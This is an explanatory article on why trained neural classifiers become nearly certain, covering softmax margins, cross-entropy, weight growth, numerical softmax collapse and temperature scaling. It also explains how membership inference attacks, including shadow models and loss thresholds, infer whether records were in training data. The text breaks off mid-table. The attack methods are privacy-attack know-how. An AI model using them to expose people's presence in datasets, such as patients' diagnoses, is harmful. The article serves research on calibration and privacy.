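# Why trained classifiers become nearly certain, and how this affects attacks that infer training data from confidence scores

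## Confidence scores, calibration and membership inference

A neural classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a hospital record, to one of a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts its parameters until it does well on a set of labelled examples. Most classifiers return a probability for every class. In modern networks, the highest probability is very often close to one, and higher than the network's accuracy justifies.

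Near-certainty makes it harder to know when to distrust a network's output. It also matters for privacy. Networks tend to give the correct class a somewhat higher probability on their training examples than on new ones, so someone who can query a network may be able to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. Researchers call this membership inference.

### From logits to confidence

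The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

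Confidence means the probability a model assigns to a class. Top confidence is the largest of these probabilities, here 0.936, and true-label confidence is the probability of the correct class. The two are equal if the photograph shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, true-label confidence is only 0.047. Calibration research mostly uses top confidence, while membership attacks mostly use true-label confidence, since the attacker usually already knows the correct label.

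Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the true-label confidence. This loss is 0.066 for the cat and 3.07 for the dog. It reaches zero only at a confidence of exactly one, so training can still reduce the loss on a correct answer with a confidence of 0.936.

A third quantity, the margin, is the true class's logit minus the "log-sum-exp" of the others (exponentiate the other logits, add them up, take the logarithm). For the cat this is 5 − log(7.39 + 2.72) = 2.69. The margin is the true-label confidence p in another form. Write z for the true logit and S for the sum of the other exponentials. Then

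p = e^z / (e^z + S) and 1 − p = S / (e^z + S).

Dividing p by 1 − p cancels their shared denominator and leaves p/(1 − p) = e^z / S. Taking logarithms gives the margin, log(p/(1 − p)) = z − log S. In the example, log(0.9362/0.0638) is 2.69, as expected. For the dog, the margin is −3.02, which is negative because the network gives the true class a probability below one half.

Expressing confidence as a margin is useful because it preserves differences that are hard to see in probabilities near one. A margin of 10 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.99995 and a margin of 20 to about 0.999999998, and both print as 1.0000 to four decimal places. This is saturation, where large differences in margin barely change the confidence. Saturation also causes numerical problems when a computer calculates with these probabilities. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien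 and colleagues (2021) found it more stable to add up the small probabilities of the wrong classes than to subtract the large one from 1, though this only works for someone who receives the whole list of probabilities.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. Few predictions in a finite dataset share exactly the same confidence, so the usual estimate groups them into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Here is an invented test set of 100 predictions.

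| Top confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.065. Here the model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin. The error alone doesn't show this, because an underconfident model can also score 0.065.

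Binning can also make a model look better calibrated than it is, because opposite errors inside one bin can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose half the predictions in the top bin have confidence 0.82 and are always right, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 80% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.90, so the bin shows no gap. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts 82 major metrics. Expected calibration error remains a common choice, but a single value of it deserves some caution.

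A classifier is overconfident when its confidence on unseen data exceeds its accuracy there. A road-sign classifier that answers at 0.99 and is right 99 times in 100 is not overconfident. Carlini and colleagues trained three image classifiers that all reached 100% accuracy on their own training sets, so confidence near one was justified on those images. On new images, accuracy was 90% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 65% for ImageNet and 60% for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Confidence near one on every new CIFAR-100 image would have been misplaced four times in ten. Overconfidence therefore describes the scores of unseen examples, which are the ones an attacker wants to tell apart from the training set.

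### The membership inference game

An example in a model's training set is a member, and any other example is a non-member. Carlini and colleagues set out the attacker's problem as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. Depending on the result, it picks an example from the training set or draws a fresh one from the same population.
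3. The attacker receives that example, with its correct label, and may query the model and sample from the population.
4. The attacker guesses which way the coin fell.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker also knows the network's architecture and training procedure, but not its trained parameters. They distinguish three things the model might return: the full list of probabilities, the confidence for the true label alone, or just the set of labels whose confidence passes a known threshold. The full list gives the attacker the most information.

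Revealing whether someone's data is in a dataset can harm them, even though it is only one bit of information. Geneticists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed how to detect a person's DNA in a pooled sample, even when it makes up less than 0.1% of the total. Their method checks, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome, whether the person's variants are closer to the pool than to a reference population, and adds up the tiny differences. They concluded that publishing only summary statistics from a genetic study does not hide who took part.

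The harm from membership inference on a trained model depends on who is in the training data. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) note that revealing membership may be harmless when the training set covers a general population. They contrast this with a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in that model's training set has cancer, so identifying a member also reveals the diagnosis.

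Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, doubt that membership inference poses much of a threat in practice. They argue that if the training data cover only part of a population, several people may fit what the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being in the data, and that if the data cover everybody, membership is already known. This argument seems strongest when the attacker has only a rough description of the target. It is weaker when the attacker has the target's actual chest X-ray, particularly if everyone in the training set shares a diagnosis.

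### Shadow models

To exploit a difference between members and non-members, the attacker has to know what it looks like, but cannot get labelled examples from the target model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard solution. The attacker trains several "shadow" models of the same kind as the target on similar data, then queries each with its own training records and an equal number of other records. Since the attacker knows which outputs are "in" and which are "out", they can train a second classifier to separate them, then apply it to the target's outputs.

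The attack worked very well on some models and barely better than guessing on others. It was tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. When the target was a Google-hosted model that sorted shopping records into 100 classes, 93.5% of the records the attack flagged were members. That model was 99.9% accurate on its training data and about 66% accurate on new data. For a census-income model that was almost equally accurate on both (84.8% and 84.2%), only 50.3% of the flagged records were members. The accuracy gap doesn't fully explain the leakage, because an Amazon-hosted model trained on the same shopping records had a wider gap (100% and 50.4%) but leaked less than Google's.

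Shokri and colleagues also tested an attacker with no real data. The attacker starts from a random record and changes a few features at a time, keeping the changes that do not lower the target's confidence in a chosen class, until the confidence is high enough to accept the record. The accepted records had an average confidence of only 0.24, in a task with 100 classes. All the shadow models' data therefore come from records the target classifies with relatively high confidence, whether a record ends up "in" or "out". A rule like "high confidence means member" is useless on such data, so the attack must rely on some finer difference. It was still precise, as 89.6% of the records it flagged were members, but it caught only about 53% of the members, down from 99% with real data.

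### Measuring an attack

Most attacks score each example and flag it as a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

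Average accuracy can mislead. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks: one identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Their average accuracy is identical, but only the first can reliably expose anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a very low false-positive rate (FPR), such as 0.1%, which measures how many members an attack can find while rarely misclassifying non-members.

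Knolle and colleagues found the same problem in real medical data. They trained 200 models per dataset and computed a separate AUC for each patient by comparing scores from models trained with and without that patient's records. AUCs over whole datasets were close to chance, but some patients had AUCs near 100%. With one large image model on a dermatology dataset, about one patient in ten had an AUC of 95% or more.

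Even a low FPR does not settle whether to believe a particular accusation, because that also depends on how rare members are. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of an epidemic, where the members are patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. What the attacker wants to know is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision: the share of flagged examples that really are members. If π is the share of members among the candidates,

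PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that the strongest current attack on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier finds roughly 10% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, 99% of the records the attack flags are members if half the candidates are members, 92% if one in ten are, and 50% if one in a hundred are.

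The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets the FPR they were aiming for. A real attacker has to choose the threshold using shadow models, because they don't know which records the target was trained on. When Jebreel and Sánchez imposed this restriction on attacks against classifiers with stronger protection against overfitting, an attack with an intended FPR of 0.001% had an actual FPR of 0.033% on average, and the rate varied widely between targets.

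### When a near-certain score is informative

The simplest attack labels the examples with the lowest loss, meaning the highest true-label confidence, as members. Carlini and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, using equal numbers of members and non-members. It was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members, which is no better than chance. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. Jayaraman and colleagues found a similar problem with shopping records. About 959 of 10,000 non-members had a loss of zero, so no threshold on the loss could bring the false positive rate much below 10%.

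It is unclear whether overconfidence helps the attacker. Zhu and colleagues write that overconfident models are more susceptible to membership inference because they give disproportionately high confidence to their training inputs. Jebreel and Sánchez also link overconfidence on training samples to successful attacks, but they cite work in which the overconfidence of modern networks makes score-based attacks produce many false positives. Members and non-members can both receive scores near one, so it can be hard to infer membership from a near-certain score. Rounding is part of the difficulty, since a member with a margin of 20 and a non-member with a margin of 10 both print as 1.0000. Also, some images are easy, and a network would be nearly certain about them whether or not they were in its training set.

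## How cross-entropy training drives confidence towards one

Margins of 10 or 20 come from the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling however large the margin of a correctly classified example already is. Solving m = log(p/(1 − p)) for the true-label confidence gives p = 1/(1 + e^−m). The loss on one example, −log p, is therefore

loss = log(1 + e^−m).

The loss is positive for every finite margin m because e^−m is positive. Its slope with respect to m is −e^−m/(1 + e^−m), which is minus the total probability of the wrong classes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves a network's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Because the slope is always negative, gradient descent can always lower the loss on a correct answer by increasing the margin, but each further increase of the same size lowers the loss by less.

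Suppose a two-class classifier gives the true class a logit of 1 and the other class −1. Because there is only one other class, the log-sum-exp over the other classes is just that class's logit, so the margin is 2. Doubling both logits doubles the margin. The last column gives the loss for the same logits when the label is the other class and the prediction is therefore wrong.

| Logits | Margin | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
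|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 2, −2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 4, −4 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |

The predicted class is the same in every row. Larger logits reduce the loss on correct predictions and increase it on wrong ones, so whether they lower the total loss depends on how many training examples the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 100 training examples all receive these logits, and the classifier is right about 99 of them. From row to row, the total loss falls from 14.7 to 5.8, then rises to 8.0. It is lowest at a margin of log 99, or about 4.6, where confidence equals the accuracy, 0.99. If the classifier is right about all 100, the total loss falls from 12.7 to 1.8 to 0.03, and it keeps falling as the margin grows.

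In this example, cross-entropy favours confidence that matches accuracy on the training set, which is often 100%. The loss does not depend on the network's accuracy on new images, which is lower.

The same thing happens with more than two classes. Doubling the logits 5, 2 and 1 from the cat photograph raises the classifier's confidence from 0.936 to 0.997. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* that multiplying all the logits by a number above one never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability.

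### Weights that grow without limit

Mathematicians know in some detail where this leads for linear classifiers. A linear two-class classifier has a list of weights, w, one for each input feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, and the sign of the sum decides the class. Training such a classifier with cross-entropy loss is called logistic regression. The margin is the size of the sum, counted as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. Training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly.

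On separable data, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. If weights w* separate the data, then from any starting point a small step in the direction of w* increases every example's margin and so lowers its loss. The gradient is therefore never zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without bound.

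Margins grow slowly during training. For a single large margin m, the slope of the loss is about e^−m in size, so the margin grows at a rate dm/dt = e^−m, where t is training time. Then e^m grows at a rate of e^m × e^−m = 1, so e^m is roughly equal to t. The margin is therefore about log t, and the loss about 1/t. Reaching a margin of 10 takes about 148 times as much training as reaching a margin of 5.

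Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the full version. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. As log t grows, the remainder matters less, and the weights point more and more in the direction of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction: among all weights of a given length, it makes the smallest training margin as large as possible. Gradient descent ends up there because each example pulls on the weights with a force of about e^−m. An example with a margin of 5 pulls 148 times harder than one with a margin of 10, so late in training only the examples nearest the boundary have much influence.

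The direction's distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, far more slowly than the loss, which shrinks like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy on new data can keep improving long after the training loss looks negligible. They prove a similar result for several classes. The final direction depends on the training algorithm, and in their experiments Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, led to a different one.

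Even the maximum-margin weights will usually misclassify some new examples, and as the weights grow, the margins of those examples become more negative. The average loss on new data then rises like log t, even if the number of mistakes is falling. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set) without regularization.

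| Epoch | Last-layer weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

A training loss of 0.00003 corresponds to a margin of about 10.4, or a confidence of 0.99997. On the validation images, which the network did not train on, mistakes became rarer while the average loss more than doubled. The network's confidence in its remaining mistakes must therefore have risen substantially. If mistakes accounted for all of the validation loss, the average loss per mistake rose from 4.2 at epoch 50 to 13.3 at epoch 4,000.

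The theorem applies to linear classifiers, and to deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes only one layer, so it does not cover this network. The network's weight norm did grow roughly logarithmically, as the theorem would predict for a linear model, but this is only an observation about one network.

### Updates that only scale the logits

In a deep network, the logits could grow because the network learns better features or just because it scales up its existing answers. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, a study of "grokking", in which a network fits its training data early on but only much later starts to do well on new data. They define naive loss minimization as a change to the weights that lowers the training loss by multiplying all the logits, for every possible input, by the same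 number above one, which does not improve any prediction.

In many networks, it is easy to scale up all the logits together. If a network has L layers, no bias terms (constants added within a layer) and a simple activation function such as ReLU, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every logit by c^L. For example, making all the weights in a three-layer network 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger. In other networks, scaling up the last layer usually increases all the logits by the same factor.

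Prieto and colleagues then measured how closely the training updates matched this direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Once the networks had reached 100% training accuracy, the similarity rose to as much as 0.9 in the output layers. A random update to thousands of weights would score close to 0. Much of what gradient descent did to those layers late in training was therefore to make their weights larger.

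To check that this scaling mattered, they built an optimizer that removes the part of each update along the current weights. With it, small networks learned modular arithmetic (addition and subtraction in which numbers wrap around at 113) without the usual long delay. It made less difference on more ordinary tasks. Accuracy stayed at 87.2% on CIFAR-10, rose from 60.0% to 62.7% on CIFAR-100 and fell from 69.3% to 69.0% on ImageNet. These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how much of an ordinary image classifier's confidence comes from pure scaling.

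Wei and colleagues trained a 40-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and recorded the average length of its logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits). The length increased over training, both for CIFAR-10 images and for photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's ten classes. In one illustration, the trained network gave a top confidence of 1.0 to an image of each kind, even though the training included weight decay, a standard method of keeping weights small.

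The length of the logit vector is an imperfect measure of confidence, because adding 10 to every logit makes the vector longer without changing any probability. However, the top confidences that Wei and colleagues plot are also concentrated near one for both kinds of image. They then changed the loss so that it depends on the vector's direction but not its length. A network trained this way gave the same two images confidences of 0.66 and 0.14, which suggests that the growing length was a cause of the high confidence, including on images the network had no basis for classifying.

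Scaling alone does not make members easier to tell from non-members. It moves both members and correctly classified non-members towards a confidence of one. With two classes, it multiplies every margin by the same number, so the examples stay in the same order.

### What stops the growth

Most training runs end long before the weights get very large. Because margins grow only logarithmically, the stopping time has a lasting effect on confidence. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with noisy labels, meaning that the input does not fully determine the class. It proves that, with the right stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. If training on separable data instead continues forever, the loss on new data becomes infinite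 and the predictions remain miscalibrated. They end up at 0 or 1, so an input that belongs to a class with probability 0.7 gets a score of 1 or 0.

The theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but gives no practical way to find it, since it depends on the true weights. Practitioners often stop when the validation loss starts to rise. In the CIFAR-10 run above, that rule would have stopped training near epoch 50, with an error of 12.4% instead of the eventual 8.9%. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend watching the validation error. This makes sense for accuracy, but the longer training leaves the model more overconfident.

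Wu and colleagues found no such trade-off in a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, where training for too long made both the loss and the error worse. The results may differ because a model that fits every label in the simulation has to fit a lot of pure noise, while CIFAR-10 has comparatively few wrong labels.

Noisy labels can also limit the growth of margins directly, as the one wrong answer in 100 did in the example at the start. If a dataset contains two identical photographs with different labels, no classifier can get both right, and a very large margin would raise the loss on one more than it lowered the loss on the other. But noisy labels limit the margins only if the model cannot fit them. Wu and colleagues consider data that vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training examples. In that case, some choice of weights almost surely fits every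 label, however noisy, and the margins grow just as they would on clean data.

Weight decay deliberately limits the growth of the weights by shrinking each one by a small fraction of its size at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as L2 regularization, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the loss. In a toy model with a single weight equal to the margin m, growth stops when the downward pull of the penalty, λm, equals the upward pull of the loss, about e^−m. With λ = 0.001, this happens at a margin of 5.2 and a confidence of 0.995. With λ = 0.0001, it happens at 7.2 and 0.9993. Weight decay guarantees a finite margin here, but changing λ tenfold moves the margin by only 2, and confidence is very close to one in both cases.

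Early stopping and weight decay are related. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of size η with the weights that minimize the loss under a weight-decay penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt). The two weight vectors never differ in direction by more than 45 degrees, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalized one. Training for longer is therefore loosely comparable to weakening the penalty.

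Adam complicates this picture. It divides each gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so it takes large steps even when the gradients are tiny. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small constant ε to the divisor, usually 10^−8. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that when training runs for long enough with weight decay, this constant largely determines the final margin. Once a weight θ has stopped changing, the step from its gradient g balances the weight decay:

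g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ.

As long as g is much larger than ε, the left-hand side has a size of about 1, so Adam keeps increasing the margin at nearly full speed. Meanwhile, the gradient shrinks like e^−m. When it falls below ε, the left-hand side is about g/ε and shrinks too, until weight decay can balance it. This happens when e^−m is roughly ε, which gives a margin of about log(1/ε). Since e^−m is also roughly the total probability of the wrong classes, that total is about ε at equilibrium.

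Barron and colleagues tested the formula on a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 31. They used an implementation of the loss that avoids the rounding errors described below.

| ε | Predicted margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−8 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| 10^−16 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

The agreement is close, but the setting is unusual. The weight decay was 1, a hundred times the 0.01 that Prieto and colleagues used when training the language model GPT-2 small, and training ran for 10,000 epochs on a few hundred sums. Without weight decay there was no equilibrium, and the margins rose past log(1/ε). Barron and colleagues say that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training. The equilibrium is better read as an upper limit that most classifiers never approach. At the default ε, this limit corresponds to a confidence of 0.99999999.

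Changing the loss can remove the pressure on logits to keep growing. The square loss penalizes the squared distance between each logit and a fixed target, so it increases when a logit overshoots. In *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*, Hui, Belkin and Wright (2023) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100 with several losses. Cross-entropy made the network overconfident, while the standard square loss made it highly underconfident.

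Their proposed loss adds to cross-entropy the average squared logit of the wrong classes, which pulls those logits towards zero. The network can no longer widen the margin by making the wrong logits more and more negative, but the true class's logit can still grow without limit, so the margin remains unbounded. The proposed loss still gave the best calibration of the three losses on 26 of 32 tasks. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the true class slightly below one, gives cross-entropy a finite optimum.

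### Where floating-point arithmetic runs out

In practice, the computed loss can reach zero because of rounding. A standard implementation calculates the logarithm of 1 + e^−m. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant binary digits, so when e^−m is small enough, the sum rounds to exactly 1 and its logarithm, the loss, is 0. The gradient for the true class, p − 1, also becomes 0 because p rounds to 1. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

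Barron and colleagues give the margin at which it begins for three common number formats. Each margin is the format's number of significant binary digits times log 2.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Threshold margin | Confidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 (16-bit) | 8 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| fp32 (32-bit) | 24 | 16.6 | 0.99999994 |
| fp64 (64-bit) | 53 | 36.7 | 1 − 10^−16 |

Logits of 9, −9 and −9, with the first class correct, give a margin of 17.3. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard 32-bit code returns zero. In bf16, the calculated loss is zero for every correct answer with a confidence above 0.996.

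After softmax collapse, training stops pushing the true logit up but keeps pushing the wrong logits down. Computing the numerators of the wrong-class gradients does not involve adding to 1, so these gradients stay positive up to a margin of about 88. With Adam, training can become unstable. While all the examples are above the collapse threshold, the gradients nearly vanish, and so does the running average that Adam divides by. Weight decay then pulls a few examples back below the threshold, their gradients reappear, and Adam divides them by a very small number. This makes the weights jump and the loss spike, and then the cycle repeats.

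Barron and colleagues found that these rounding errors also kept the margins smaller. Calculating the loss from the margin with a function designed for the logarithm of numbers very close to 1 avoids the errors, because the program never rounds 1 + e^−m. With ε at 10^−8, the network on the addition task reached a margin of 17.9 with this corrected loss. With the standard loss, it ended at 13.0 in 32-bit arithmetic and at 5.1 in bf16.

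Collapse can also stop a network from learning further. In the modular arithmetic experiments of Prieto and colleagues, accuracy on new sums stopped improving once enough training examples had collapsed, and this happened earlier with 32-bit than with 64-bit precision. To confirm the cause, they took a network that was still improving and artificially removed the true class's gradient from epoch 6,000 onwards, and that network stopped improving too.

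Nearly all of this evidence comes from small arithmetic tasks, which a network can memorize quickly and then train on for thousands of epochs. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) reports softmax collapse in two image classifiers as well. One was a small network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, where collapse also occurred with plain stochastic gradient descent. The other was an 18-layer residual network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, whose logits grew too large for 32-bit arithmetic and eventually for 64-bit arithmetic.

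These training runs were still unusual. Both networks trained for a million steps, about 13 times as many as in Wei and colleagues' 200-epoch run. The residual network also lacked batch normalization, a standard component that keeps the values inside a network within a moderate range. Van den Beemt and colleagues attribute part of the logit growth to its absence. Soudry and colleagues' network is probably more typical. Its average training loss after 4,000 epochs corresponds to a margin of 10.4, well below the 32-bit threshold, though some examples may have exceeded it.

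### Overconfidence in small models

The argument so far seems to attribute overconfidence to large models, because a network with enough parameters fits every training label, and from then on only larger margins can lower the loss. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) tests this explanation with logistic regression on data that follow a logistic model, using many more examples than parameters. The data are not separable and the best weights are finite, so none of the mechanisms for unlimited growth applies.

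The fitted model is overconfident anyway. Bai and colleagues prove that whenever it predicts a class with probability p above one half, the true probability of that class is less than p. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples.

This overconfidence arises because the fitted weights differ from the true ones in length and direction. Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have length 1.1, and their cosine similarity is 0.95. When the model predicts a probability of 0.9, its margin is log 9, or 2.20, but the true margin averages only 2.20 × 0.95/1.1 = 1.90. The true margin also varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.31, because the fitted weights miss part of what determines the class. Averaging the true probability over these inputs gives about 0.866. Most of the gap comes from the smaller average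 margin. The variation adds a little because the probability curve flattens above one half, so a decrease in the margin lowers the probability more than an equal increase raises it.

The proof assumes that inputs are normally distributed, that there is no regularization, and that the numbers of parameters and examples both go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The last assumption matters because, if the number of parameters stays fixed while the data grow, classical statistics predicts that a fitted model is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident. Bai and colleagues argue that a fixed ratio is more realistic, and their simulations support this. With 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the fitted models were always overconfident, and more so with fewer examples.

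Bai and colleagues also found overconfidence when they fitted logistic regression to 25,000 real images from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 pixel values per image. Real labels do not follow a logistic model, so they then replaced them with random labels drawn from the fitted model's own probabilities. This made the model's form correct by construction, but the overconfidence got worse.

Overconfidence is not inevitable, however. The proof relies on the logistic curve flattening out above one half. With a curve designed to get steeper there first, Bai and colleagues obtained a model that was slightly underconfident, though only for predictions between about 0.50 and 0.51.

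Large models therefore cannot be the only cause of overconfidence, but they can make it much worse. The small model's overconfidence shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, and an L2 penalty generally reduces it further. But when a model can separate its training data, longer training pushes every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1.

Even small models of the right form tend to have slightly lower loss on members than on non-members, for a reason that does not depend on separability. The fitted weights have the lowest possible loss on the training set, so their training loss is no higher than that of the true weights. The true weights have the lowest expected loss on new data, and their expected loss on the training set is the same because they do not depend on which examples it contains. The fitted model's expected loss is therefore no higher on its training examples than on new ones.

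## How overconfident trained classifiers are

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested the much larger networks then in use on ten image and text datasets and found that they were overconfident. Most had expected calibration errors between 4% and 10%. The table gives some of their results. Its last column shows the error after temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

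| Dataset | Network | Test error | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Residual, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet | Residual, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| House numbers | Residual, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| News articles | Averaging, 3 layers | 20.1% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

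A classifier whose confidence was one in every prediction would have a calibration error equal to its test error. The CIFAR-10 network's calibration error was about three quarters of its test error, and the ImageNet network's was about a quarter. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a 1998 design, was wrong far more often than the residual network, but its confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues then varied the networks one feature at a time. On CIFAR-100, making a residual network deeper or wider reduced its test error but substantially increased its calibration error. Adding batch normalization to a six-layer network made it slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay improved calibration, even well after accuracy had started to fall. These results fit the account of growing margins, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown what causes overconfidence.

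They also recorded the test loss of a 110-layer network during training on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate at epoch 250, loss and error both dropped sharply. After that, the loss rose again while the error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting only in its probabilities. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their CIFAR-10 run.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat photograph's logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736. A temperature below one raises confidence. The predicted class does not change, so the accuracy does not change either.

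Guo and colleagues choose the temperature T by minimizing the cross-entropy loss on validation data, with the network's parameters fixed. Suppose a two-class classifier gives its predicted class a logit of 2 and the other class −2 on each of 100 validation examples, and classifies 90 of them correctly. Its confidence is 0.982 on each example. The loss is lowest when confidence equals the accuracy of 0.9, which requires a difference of log 9, or 2.20, between the logits. The difference is now 4, so the best temperature is 4/2.20 = 1.82.

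In general, many examples with different logits have to share one temperature. Guo and colleagues derive that, at the best temperature, the true class's logit equals the probability-weighted average of all the logits, with both averaged over the validation set. In the example, the true class's logit averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, and the probability-weighted average is also 1.6 when the confidence is 0.9.

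The validation data must be separate from the training data. If the classifier classifies every training example correctly, a temperature fitted to those examples would approach zero and make the model more overconfident.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, worked better overall on the image datasets than methods with many more parameters. Fitting a separate scale for each class gave nearly the same scale for all of them, so most of the miscalibration in these networks came from logits that were too large overall. Fitting a full matrix of weights led to overfitting on the validation set and raised the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 residual network from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling did not help on a set of Reuters news stories, where the calibration error was already below 1%.

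### Saturation in recent classifiers

Even small image classifiers give extremely high probabilities. In *ADS-C*, a paper on preventing people from copying a model through its outputs, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured top confidence and the gap between the two largest logits.

| Dataset | Network | Median top confidence | Logit gap: 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
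| CIFAR-10 | Residual, 56 layers | above 0.99999 | 3.9 | 14.4 | 21.0 |
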